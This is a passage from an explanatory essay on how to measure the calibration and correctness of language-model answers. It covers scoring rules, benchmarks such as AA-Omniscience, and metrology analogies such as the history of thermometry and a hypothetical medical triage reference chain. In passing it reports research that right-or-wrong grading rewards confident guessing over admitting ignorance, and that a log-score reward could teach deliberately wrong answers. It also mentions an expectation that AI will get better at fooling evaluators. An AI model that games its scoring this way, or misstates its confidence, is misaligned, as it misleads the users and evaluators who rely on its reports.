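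The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to prompt it for a number or a phrase. This works even when users cannot see token probabilities, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues used it in their benchmark. It can also produce awkward sentences, such as Kalai and colleagues' example of a model stating that it is 1/365 certain of somebody's birthday.

Finally, an evaluator can ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. If seven of ten replies name Canberra, the confidence is 0.7. This takes ten times as much computation, and a person or program must decide which free-text replies mean the same thing. A model can also repeat the same mistake ten times. *BSDetector*, a method by Chen and Mueller, therefore uses both the agreement between replies and the model's evaluation of its own answer. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*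 (2026), Chen and Mueller found it better than the alternatives at identifying wrong answers from GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

These methods do not all estimate the same thing. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the calibration of a response from the calibration of a capability, and shows that the best confidence differs between them. A model that answers a question correctly in seven of ten attempts has a 70% success rate on it. But the engineer is judging a single reply, and if that reply differs from most of the others, its chance of being right is well below 70%. The 70% figure is more useful to someone choosing which model to send the question to.

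Measuring accuracy on long answers first requires deciding what counts as an error, because a biography with twenty statements is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. Kalai and colleagues count a response with even one falsehood as an error, though they agree that degrees of error would be more natural. Under this strict rule, if each of twenty statements independently has a 95% chance of being true, the biography is free of errors only 36% of the time.

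Evaluators therefore split long answers into claims and check each one. *FActScore*, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, breaks a text into short "atomic" facts and reports the share that a chosen source supports. *KGHaluBench* (2026) first compares the response with a description of the person or thing asked about, then checks individual facts only in responses that pass. It reports the share of attempted responses that fail the first stage, which is meant to show how broad the model's knowledge is. It also reports the number of incorrect facts divided by the highest score the model could have reached, which is meant to show depth.

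Once a text is split into claims, each claim can have its own confidence, which can be checked in the same way as for short answers. How to split the text is a matter of judgement, though. "She studied physics in Vienna from 1920 to 1924" could be one claim or four, and the choice changes the score. Claims from the same text also tend to be wrong together, for example when the model has confused two people of the same name. Twenty claims from one biography are therefore weaker evidence than answers to twenty separate questions.

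### Scoring a hundred answers

Suppose a model has answered 100 questions and attached one of two confidences to each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | −0.05 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It takes the size of the gap in each bin, ignoring its sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each bin:

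ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. Here it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The survey also lists the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and comes to 0.10 in this case.

Chance alone produces a calibration error above zero. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 60 answers at 0.9 and 40 at 0.6 would have an average calibration error of about 0.04, since the share of correct answers in each bin would rarely match the stated confidence exactly. The gap at 0.9 is probably real, because it is about two and a half times the standard error for a calibrated model, but the gap at 0.6 could easily be due to chance.

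Calibration error has a worse weakness, which the forecaster who always says 30% also shows. The model got 74 of the 100 answers right. If it had stated a confidence of 0.74 every time, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

The Brier score penalises this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum of squares and a wrong one adds 0.81. For the original confidences, the sum is 48 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 + 26 × 0.16 + 14 × 0.36 = 19.4, or 0.194 per answer.

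| Version of the confidences | Calibration error | Brier score | Chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.194 | 0.59 |
| Always 0.74 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |
| Recalibrated: 0.80 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.59 |

The last column gives AUROC, a common measure of ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Recalibration doesn't change AUROC because it keeps the answers in the same order.

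The constant confidence of 0.74 has a slightly better Brier score than the original confidences. Miscalibration adds 0.007 to the original score, while treating all answers alike adds about 0.005 to the constant's score. Both penalties are small because the two groups of answers do not differ much in quality.

Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which means that stating confidence honestly gives the best expected score. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first part depends on what the model states, and it is zero when q equals p. The second part depends on how hard the questions are, so Brier scores from different tests are not comparable. A program that guesses at random among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875, almost the same as the recalibrated model above, though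 it is right only a quarter of the time. A model that is right 75% of the time but always claims certainty scores 0.25, which is worse. This may explain why several reasonably accurate models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline of ffrench-Constant and colleagues.

With a threshold of 75%, the engineer acts on the 60 answers in the upper group, whether they are labelled 0.9 or 0.80, and gains 48 − 3 × 12 = 12 hours. If every answer is labelled 0.74, the engineer never acts and gains nothing. If a wrong change wastes six hours instead of three, the threshold rises to about 86%. An engineer who trusts the original 0.9 then still acts on the 60 answers and loses 24 hours, while one who uses the recalibrated 0.80 leaves the settings alone.

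Histogram binning recalibrates a model by replacing each stated confidence with the share of correct answers in its bin, which gives the 0.80 and 0.65 in the table. Temperature scaling is more rigid because it divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, T. For a single probability p, the equivalent is to divide the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by T. A T of about 1.6 correctly turns 0.9 into 0.80, but it also turns 0.6 into 0.56 when the share of correct answers was 0.65. This happens because a single T either moves all confidences towards a half or moves them all away from it. Platt scaling also adds an offset to the log-odds, and with two adjustable numbers it can match both groups.

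The gap at 0.6 may be due to chance, so a more flexible correction is not necessarily better. The zeros in the table are guaranteed, because the correction is scored on the same 100 answers it was derived from. A fair test would apply it to other answers, and a separate test would be needed to show whether it holds for new kinds of question.

### What the tests have found

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that dividing the logits by a single temperature removed most of their image classifiers' overconfidence on most datasets. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct, also became more reliable as models grew, but P(IK), the probability it gives that it knows the answer, was poorly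 calibrated on new kinds of task.

The models people use have had further training that can spoil their calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, when it learns to predict text, but not after reinforcement learning, when developers reward some outputs over others.

The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* tested commercially available models on a range of tasks and found that they were overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, a pattern psychologists have also found in people. A simple correction fitted to hard questions would therefore make confidence on easy ones less accurate, and users often do not know which kind of question they are asking. Models that reason before answering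 gave more finely graded confidences.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues used 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored the models by Brier score. Two of the models did better than the human tester. Larger models and longer reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Their questions were few and had fixed options, so the comparison with a person says little about free text.

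ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's confidences on the open conjectures set by Khaitan and colleagues are the opposite of the constant 0.74. An audit removed 13 of the 100 conjectures, and the model attempted the other 87. Its average stated confidence was about six times its success rate, but the AUROC was 0.714, meaning that a conjecture the model resolved had the higher confidence in about 71% of comparisons with one it did not. This AUROC is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.1, because only nine attempts succeeded. If it is about right, the confidences are useful after rescaling. A mathematician who had seen this record would read 60% as nearer 10%, and could still use the confidences to choose which conjectures to try first.

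### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The best-known explanation for overconfident models comes from Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. It has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to match the distribution of text it sees. If its probabilities for plausible statements were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the training loss, so training tends to remove the mismatch. The resulting base model is therefore roughly calibrated, meaning its probabilities fit the text, but it can still generate falsehoods. If a person's birthday is not in the training data, a calibrated model spreads its probability over the whole year, and whichever date it writes is almost certainly wrong. For arbitrary facts like these, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that the error rate after pretraining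 is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Errors are still avoidable. A program could answer questions using a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood. It would model human text poorly, so it would be uncalibrated in this sense.

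The second part of the paper concerns what happens after pretraining. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, so a model optimised for such tests should always guess. The researchers asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine graded answers as strictly right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, *WildBench*, a language model grades answers on a scale, and the researchers suspect that it may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that includes some invented content.

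They propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks and stating the rule in the question. The instruction would state a threshold t and explain that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. The penalty of 3 is the same as in the engineer's first problem (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip). An evaluator could then run the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model's answers are right often enough at each. They call this behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to state a probability.

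The paper's argument is about incentives and rests on a review of benchmarks rather than a training experiment. The paper acknowledges that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are crude categories, and that the right penalty depends on the user and the task. The threshold in a benchmark would be somewhat arbitrary, but the test would at least be fair because the threshold is given to the model in advance.

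### Rewarding honest confidence

Other researchers have since built the incentive into training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over all the same thresholds, as if the model served many users who differ in how much a mistake harms them.

Multiplying the scoring rule by 1 − t keeps the penalties bounded, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model that states confidence p answers every user whose threshold is below p. Adding up over thresholds from 0 to p gives p − p²/2 for a right answer and −p²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling both gives 1 − (1 − p)² and −p², which is one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. Under this rule, the Brier score averages what a model's confidence is worth to people with different stakes, which is a better reason for using it than mathematical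 convenience.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with the same formula. When the stated confidence is honest, the expected reward is p², where p is the probability that the answer is right, so the model does best by giving the answer it is most likely to get right. They point out that not every proper scoring rule has this property. With the logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors without limit, an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.31. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of zero, gets 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers on purpose.

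They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions from *HotpotQA*, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They split the data equally between questions with neither, one or both of the needed paragraphs removed, so that the model could not answer some questions from the text and had reason to be unsure. An answer counted as right only if it matched the answer key exactly.

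| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate model trained to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The scores in the second row, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.50, are exactly what a model would get if it were right 63% of the time and always claimed to be certain. The usual reward therefore seems to have produced a model whose stated confidence gave no information about whether its answers were right. Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. On a collection of mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

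Ranking improved less than calibration. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always gave 62.1% as its confidence would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of about 0.235, while the trained model's Brier score was 0.21. The separate judging model did nearly as well, but it requires training and running two models. Averaging the token probabilities gave the highest AUROC in the comparison, 0.72, but a calibration error of 0.36. For this model, the token probabilities already held useful information about which answers were correct, but they were on the wrong scale.

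Similar methods have followed. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score to confidences that a model writes as text, and proves that the resulting loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence token nearest its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds to the reward the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

### Guessing rates and calibration error

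Public comparisons of models often use a different figure, such as the "hallucination rate" that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes from its benchmark *AA-Omniscience*. The leading models' rates differed widely in fall 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

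It is easy to read these as error rates or as measures of miscalibration, and they are neither. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how the benchmark works. In its first version it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, all with short, exact answers. Models get no search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting they do not know is better than giving a wrong answer. A second language model then sorts each reply into one of four classes. When the key gives the energy content of a kind of coal coke as 24.8 million Btu per short ton, a reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is

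incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The rate leaves out correct answers. A rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra means that, of the questions it did not get right, it answered 59% wrongly and abstained or was only partly right on the rest. For a model with good knowledge, the share of its answers that are wrong is much lower than this rate. Gemini 4 Argon got 48% of the questions right, so its 4% rate amounts to about two wrong answers per hundred questions.

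The worked example shows why the hallucination rate is not a calibration error. If the model answers all 100 questions, 26 are wrong and none are unattempted, so its hallucination rate is 100% whether it uses the original, constant or recalibrated confidences. If it instead declines the 40 questions on which it is less confident, it gives 12 wrong answers and leaves 40 unattempted. The rate drops to 12/52, or 23%, even though the model's knowledge and confidences are unchanged. A model that answers every question with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero and a hallucination rate of 100%. One that declines 99 questions and gets the hundredth wrong with complete certainty has a hallucination rate of 1% and a calibration error of 1.

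The benchmark's main score, now called the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It can move in the opposite direction. In the example, it falls from 74 − 26 = 48 to 48 − 12 = 36 when the model declines the 40 questions, because a mistake loses only one point, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being correct is above 50%. A model that always abstained would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. They note this problem and add that no model came close to always abstaining.

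Two models can therefore have nearly the same net score with different mixes of right and wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that, on the earlier version of the benchmark, Argon got 50% right with a hallucination rate of 15%, and GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a rate of 51%. Their net scores were 42 and 43. Per hundred questions, Astra gave about 13 more right answers and 11 more wrong ones. An engineer who can look up whatever the model declines to answer would probably prefer Argon, and one who has no other source might prefer Astra.

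Comparisons over time also need care. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. The next month, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped questions that had become too easy to tell models apart. Astra's rate barely moved, from 51% to 50%, but Argon's fell from 15% to 4%. Removing easy questions should leave most of a model's failures in place, so the change in the question set does not obviously explain Argon's fall.

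Jackson and colleagues describe what they measure as "knowledge calibration", which is a looser use of the word. It is related to confidence calibration, since choosing to answer implies some minimum confidence, but their prompt does not state what that minimum should be. The net score implies 50%, while a model could reasonably interpret an instruction to avoid wrong answers as asking for 90%. The gap between 59% and 4% therefore reflects both how well a model separates what it knows from what it does not and how cautious it is when the rule is vague. To test confidence calibration with the same questions, an evaluator would have to collect a probability with every answer, or repeat the test at several stated thresholds as Kalai and colleagues propose.

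## The view that reference standards for AI answers can be built

However an evaluator collects a model's confidences, someone has to decide which answers were right. On the metrological view, the answer key and the grader must both be checked against a more accurate reference, and no national institute supplies one for open-ended answers. Some staff of metrology institutes see building one as work still to be done. The history of their field supports this view, because the people who built the first reference standards had only instruments they could not yet trust.

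### How thermometry began

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes a circularity in measuring temperature, which he calls the problem of nomic measurement. The maker of a liquid thermometer needs a rule for converting the length of the column into a temperature. Finding that rule requires comparing lengths with temperatures known in some other way, which takes a thermometer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theory can't help at the start, because nobody can apply a theory of heat to real objects before settling how to measure temperature.

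Early thermometer makers marked the height of the liquid in freezing water and in boiling water, then divided the space between into equal parts. This works only if the liquid expands evenly. Mercury and alcohol cannot both do so, because when a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, an alcohol one reads about 44. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to choose between liquids by mixing equal amounts of hot and cold water and checking which thermometer read halfway, and mercury came closest. But he assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same heat whether the water is cold or hot, and testing that assumption requires an accurate thermometer.

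Some philosophers proposed that scientists avoid this problem by picking one liquid and defining temperature by it. The encyclopedia's objection is that this makes the choice arbitrary and permanent, whereas scientists choose standards based on evidence and later replace them with better ones.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without a theory of heat. If temperature is a quantity, a bath cannot have two temperatures, so thermometers of the same type should at least agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers were more consistent, so Regnault preferred them. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* calls this comparability a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity. Regnault had no final proof because he could always have varied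 something else, so at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough.

The fixed points needed similar work. Water can heat well past its usual boiling temperature without boiling, so "the temperature of boiling water" was not a single temperature. Lecture notes on Chang's book at NYU explain how it could still serve as a fixed point. Superheating was easy to prevent, because ordinary water full of dissolved air boils normally in a slightly dirty or rough vessel. Henry Cavendish also advised hanging the thermometer in the steam instead of the water.

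Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. Each round starts from an imperfect standard that people accept, and they use what they learn with it to correct it. People first judged hot and cold by touch. They accepted the thermoscope, a tube without numbers in which a liquid's level moves with heat, because it mostly agreed with touch, and later they let it overrule touch. For example, the same bowl of lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water, but the thermoscope stays at one level. Numbered thermometers then made the idea of temperature more precise. With them, physicists could test theories of heat more strictly, and the theories helped them build better thermometers.

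The circle would be vicious if it returned its starting assumption whatever the world was like, but these rounds could have failed. If air thermometers had disagreed with one another as badly as the mercury ones did, Regnault would have had no candidate. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen adds that the history looks sound both today, when physics can explain why the air thermometer came close, and from the position of people living through it. They could see only that instruments and theories fitted together better after each round, but that was still a reason to go on. *On Inventing Temperature and the realness of properties*, a reader's essay on the book, draws a practical rule from how temperature measurement was extended to pottery kilns, where ordinary thermometers break. The rule is to try several different methods and believe the ones that agree.

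Chang's account is about thermometers, and applying it to AI answers is a further step. Expert panels, answer keys and graders take the place of the crude instruments, and "a correct answer to this kind of question" is the vague concept to be sharpened. Regnault's test carries over fairly directly. Two separately recruited panels mark the same answers using the same written instructions. If they often disagree, the instructions do not yet define clearly what counts as correct, and must be rewritten before the key can serve as a reference. Even if they agree, they may share an error.

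The parallel with thermometry has weak points. Thermometry took about four centuries to get from the first thermoscopes, around 1600, to the present definition of the kelvin in 2019, and the quantity being measured stayed the same throughout. Models, and the things people ask of them, change within months. Thermometry could also draw on physics. Thomas Kuhn argued that good measurement usually comes after theory. Chemists, for example, trusted John Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions even though some of the best measurements contradicted it, and then improved their techniques by assuming it. Nobody has a law like that for sound medical or legal advice, so references for AI answers might have to rest on agreement, without a theory, for a long time.

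### References that rest on agreement

Metrologists already work with many references of this kind. Laboratories measure some hormones, vaccines and clotting factors by their biological effect, because the molecules vary and their mass would not describe what they do. The World Health Organization (WHO) distributes ampoules of these substances from a single batch and declares how many International Units each ampoule contains. For example, WHO assigned 650 International Units per ampoule to one standard for chorionic gonadotrophin, the hormone that pregnancy tests detect. The VIM's third edition lists this standard as an example of an international measurement standard, along with the old prototype kilogram.

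Because the ampoules define the unit, the uncertainty comes from differences between ampoules and from errors in comparing a laboratory's own samples with them. When stocks run low, a group of laboratories compares a new batch with the old one, and WHO assigns the new batch a value that keeps the size of the unit as close as possible to what it was. A body in charge of an AI test set would face a similar job whenever questions leaked into training data and it had to replace them.

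Biological standards must also be what metrologists call commutable, meaning that the reference material behaves in a test as patients' samples do. The ISO/IEC draft has an entry for commutability. Purified hormone sometimes behaves differently from hormone in blood, and test questions for a chatbot could fail in the same way. A doctor writing a question tends to include all the relevant symptoms and nothing else, whereas a frightened patient often leaves some out or mentions irrelevant ones.

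Agreed scales can also be a stage on the way to SI traceability. Gas measurement has a long tradition of scales based on artefacts and not traceable to the SI, according to BIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting*, the minutes of a 2026 CIPM session. BIPM now runs comparisons of greenhouse-gas and air-quality standards, and the minutes describe central coordination as the more effective way to bring such a community to SI traceability.

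Engineers define hardness by the procedure that measures it. In the Rockwell C test, a machine presses a diamond cone into a piece of metal under a prescribed load. The hardness is 100 minus the number of 0.002 mm units in the depth of the lasting dent, so a dent of 0.08 mm gives a hardness of 60. A different cone or load gives a number on a different scale. Possolo and colleagues class this hardness as an ordinal property, because steel at 60 is harder than steel at 50 but a ten-point difference does not represent a fixed amount of hardness. They accept that a method stated by convention can define a national standard.

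Mineralogists use an even simpler reference, a set of ten minerals from talc to diamond that Friedrich Mohs ranked by which scratches which. If a specimen scratches fluorite (4) and apatite (5) scratches it, its hardness is between the two. Possolo and colleagues count this comparison as a way to establish traceability to the Mohs scale. Graders who rate answers as poor, acceptable or good could use a similar set of sample answers that experts had placed at each level.

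Blood groups have no order. A laboratory identifies a patient's group by mixing their red cells with antibodies against the A and B antigens and noting which antibodies make the cells clump. It checks the antibodies on cells of known group. Under NIST's guidance, such a result can be traceable, as with a DNA base, if the relevant community accepts the reference. For AI answers, this condition may be harder to meet than the technical ones, because developers, professionals and regulators would all have to accept the same panel's judgement.

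The new chapter on nominal properties in the draft fourth edition of the VIM also has entries for examination uncertainty, examination traceability and reference examination procedures. The scope of metrology itself is less settled. In its 2023 draft, the JCGM widened the definition of "metrology" to include nominal properties, because most national institutes already deal with them, but kept "measurement" limited to quantities after members disagreed strongly. In the 2026 draft, it kept the existing definitions of both words and acknowledged nominal properties in notes.

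Expressing doubt about a classification also caused difficulty. JCGM's minutes of January 2026 describe a proposal to define measurement uncertainty as the doubt that remains after measuring. About two thirds of the roughly 450 people who responded at a webinar favoured it, but half wanted more justification. The working group on vocabulary returned to the old definition and relied on an existing vocabulary for clinical laboratories for "examination uncertainty".

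The new edition was still unpublished in June 2026, when the ISO/IEC catalogue listed it as "Not Published" and BIPM's *JCGM Publications* offered the third edition. If JCGM's member organisations vote to accept the text, the committee will consider editorial corrections before publication and leave technical objections for a later edition. The committee next meets on 22 January 2027.

### What metrologists have found missing

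Agnès Delaborde heads the department that evaluates AI systems at LNE, France's national metrology institute. In *Enhancing Control of Generative AI Through Metrology* (2024), a talk to the directors of other national institutes, she considered how each principle of metrology would apply to systems that generate text and images.

Most of her entries are questions. On units, she observed that AI researchers have commonly accepted metrics, but that these are not units of measurement. On calibration, she asked whether to use formal proof or testing, and how to calibrate a software test bench, the program that puts questions to a system and scores the replies. On traceability, she asked what the reference methods would be when a system has many parts, applications and settings. On uncertainty, she asked which factors influence performance and over what operating domain, and on accuracy, where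 reference values would come from. On conformity assessment, which means checking a product against requirements, she found that the framework was still being developed and lacked reference values and methods.

A list of gaps does not show that anyone can fill them. Delaborde concluded that metrology for generative AI is necessary, that many research questions remain, and that the economic and regulatory needs are immediate. Her question about the test bench has at least a partial answer. An evaluator can give a grader replies whose quality experts have already judged, and comparing its scores with that reference can lead to a correction.

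In March 2026 the CIPM Forum on Metrology and Digitalization, which advises the CIPM on digital matters, spent a day of its meeting at BIPM on AI. BIPM's *Keynote presentations from FORUM-MD 2026* (2026) quotes Louise Wright of NPL, who says the principles behind trusted measurements can also apply to AI systems. She wants traceable training and test data, tests aimed at clearly defined risks, and an uncertainty evaluation with each output.

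The fullest account of the discussion is *Report from the CIPM Forum on Metrology and Digitalization (FORUM-MD)* (2026), a set of slides that Patrick Rourke of Canada's National Research Council prepared for the CIPM's thermometry committee. Martina Paul, who co-leads the ISO and IEC working group on conformity assessment of AI, warned that deciding whether a language model's output is correct quickly becomes complicated, so the domain has to be narrow. Laboratory accreditation is similarly narrow and covers only named tests. A general chatbot would need a separate reference for each use that anyone wanted to vouch for, and most uses would have none.

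The panel discussion produced the most specific advice on test sets. The best reference set is one its keepers fully understand, even if it is not the cleanest, and they must keep it private so that it doesn't end up in developers' training data. Full understanding would presumably mean knowing who wrote each question, why its answer was marked correct, how much experts disagreed and how hard the question has proved. A question can stay in the set even if three in ten doctors disagree with its answer, provided the keepers have recorded the disagreement. Boiling water was a similar case, because slightly dirty vessels gave a more dependable fixed point than very clean ones.

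Keeping the question set private conflicts with the documentation that traceability requires, because users cannot inspect the questions. Accreditation is a possible compromise. The keepers could publish their method and uncertainty figures and show the questions to assessors in confidence, much as assessors already inspect calibration laboratories.

Other remarks at the workshop were less hopeful. Panellists expected the large AI developers not to take national institutes seriously. That is a major obstacle if a reference needs the acceptance of its community, even if the draft resolution on digital metrology for the 2026 General Conference on Weights and Measures encourages the work. The panellists advised the institutes to work with governments on regulation. They also expected AI to get better at fooling the institutes, which would therefore need to keep human experts who can test it.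 Jeff Gust of Fluke, a maker of measuring instruments, is developing an AI product that reads instrument displays by webcam. His talk showed that AI developers may be delighted with a success rate of 10% or 50% that would appal a metrologist.

### A chain for medical answers

In an invented example of how such a standard could work, adults in one country describe a symptom in writing, and a chatbot replies in free text. A reply is right if it advises the correct degree of urgency: call an ambulance, see a doctor today, see a doctor within a week, or manage at home. The written definition of these four levels plays the role that the definition of the kelvin plays for a thermometer.

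The next level below the definition is a primary set of 300 questions. Nine doctors judge each question separately, then discuss the ones they disagree on. They record the answer key as probabilities, as NIST suggests for a DNA base. For example, the key for one question might be 85% "today", 12% "within a week" and 3% "ambulance".

To estimate this key's uncertainty, the institute recruits a second panel and gives it the same instructions. Suppose that scoring the same replies with each panel's key typically gives shares of right answers that differ by about 6 percentage points. Each key then has a standard uncertainty of about 6/√2, or roughly 4 points. This is a minimum, because doctors trained in the same way may make the same mistakes.

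The 300 questions in the primary set are too few and too valuable for daily use, so two doctors write a key for a secondary set of 1,000. They also write their own key for the primary questions without seeing the panel's, and their errors on it are used to estimate the uncertainty of the secondary set, say 2 points.

Next comes the automated grader, a program that reads each reply and passes or fails it. The panel has judged 500 replies, 400 right and 100 wrong. The grader passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. If the true share of right replies is p, the share it passes is

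q = 0.95p + 0.10(1 − p), so p = (q − 0.10) / 0.85.

The chatbot answers the 1,000 secondary questions, and the grader passes 78% of the answers. The corrected result is 0.68/0.85, or 80%. This is metrological calibration in the full sense because it includes a comparison against a reference and a rule that turns an indication into a result. Estimating the grader's error rates from a limited number of replies adds about 1.3 percentage points of uncertainty, and using a sample of 1,000 questions adds 1.5.

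| Link | Counterpart in the thermometer's chain | Standard uncertainty added (points) | Combined so far (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary set with the panel's key | The national institute's calibration | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Secondary set with two doctors' key | The accredited laboratory's calibration | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Automated grader | The correction to the clinic's thermometer | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| The chatbot's 1,000 replies | The clinic's reading | 1.5 | 4.9 |

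Doubling the last figure gives a result of 80% ± 10%. An evaluator who allowed only for sampling and did not correct for the grader's errors would have reported 78% ± 3%. If the chatbot's average stated confidence were 90%, that evaluator would call it clearly overconfident. With the full chain, the 10-point gap is about as large as the uncertainty, so the verdict is borderline.

The panel's answer key, at the top of the chain, contributes the most uncertainty. In the clinic's chain, the national institute at the top contributed the least, and halving its uncertainty made no difference that a user could see. Here, even an unlimited supply of secondary questions would only narrow the result to about ±9%, whereas halving the panel's uncertainty would narrow it to ±7%. A larger panel would average out individual mistakes but not an error that the whole profession shares. No higher panel exists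 to detect such an error, though recorded patient outcomes could for some questions. The step from test questions to real conversations is also uncertain, but the institute can sample real conversations and send them to the panel.

The total would also rise from 4.5 points to 6 if the two doctors and the panel misjudged the same kinds of case, because their contributions would then add directly.

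The secondary set will eventually leak, and its replacement may be harder or easier. Psychologists have a tool for this, the Rasch model, which they use to calibrate questionnaires. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and sets

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty,

where p is the chance of a right answer. A chatbot that gets 80% on questions of difficulty 0 has an ability of about 1.4, and on questions of difficulty 1 it should get about 60%. If several chatbots' scores on the new set fall by the amounts that the model predicts, the institute can treat the new set as harder and keep the old scale. Mark Wilson argues that such models can build measurement standards in the metrologist's sense, as the encyclopedia reports. It also warns that a good statistical fit does not settle what a questionnaire measures. Two sets of questions could agree perfectly and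 both reward something other than sound advice.

The institute would have to improve the panel's answer key over repeated rounds, as happened in thermometry. Some disagreements among the doctors would come from the definition, for instance if it leaves unclear whether phoning a nurse counts as seeing a doctor today. The institute would then reword the definition and ask the doctors again. It could also recheck the key where a strong chatbot disagrees with it, because the key is sometimes wrong in those cases.

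A panel that reviewed only those disagreements would move the key towards the chatbot in every round. Suppose a chatbot differs from the key on 60 of the 300 primary questions, and so scores 80%. The panel re-examines those 60 and finds that the chatbot was right on 12, which raises its score to 84%. But the chatbot and the key may both be wrong on some of the 240 questions where they agreed, which the panel has not examined. If it re-examines 60 of these, chosen at random, and finds 3 errors, about 12 of the 240 are probably wrong, and the estimated score returns to 80%. To prevent this bias, the institute would have to mix both kinds of question together and hide the chatbot's answers from the doctors.

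## The view that open-ended answers cannot have a reference standard

The triage example works because every doctor on the panel is answering the same question. When they disagree, the institute can treat the spread of their judgements as uncertainty about one value, and the patient's outcome is evidence about that value. Much of what people ask a chatbot may have no such value, in which case a larger panel would not help to find it.

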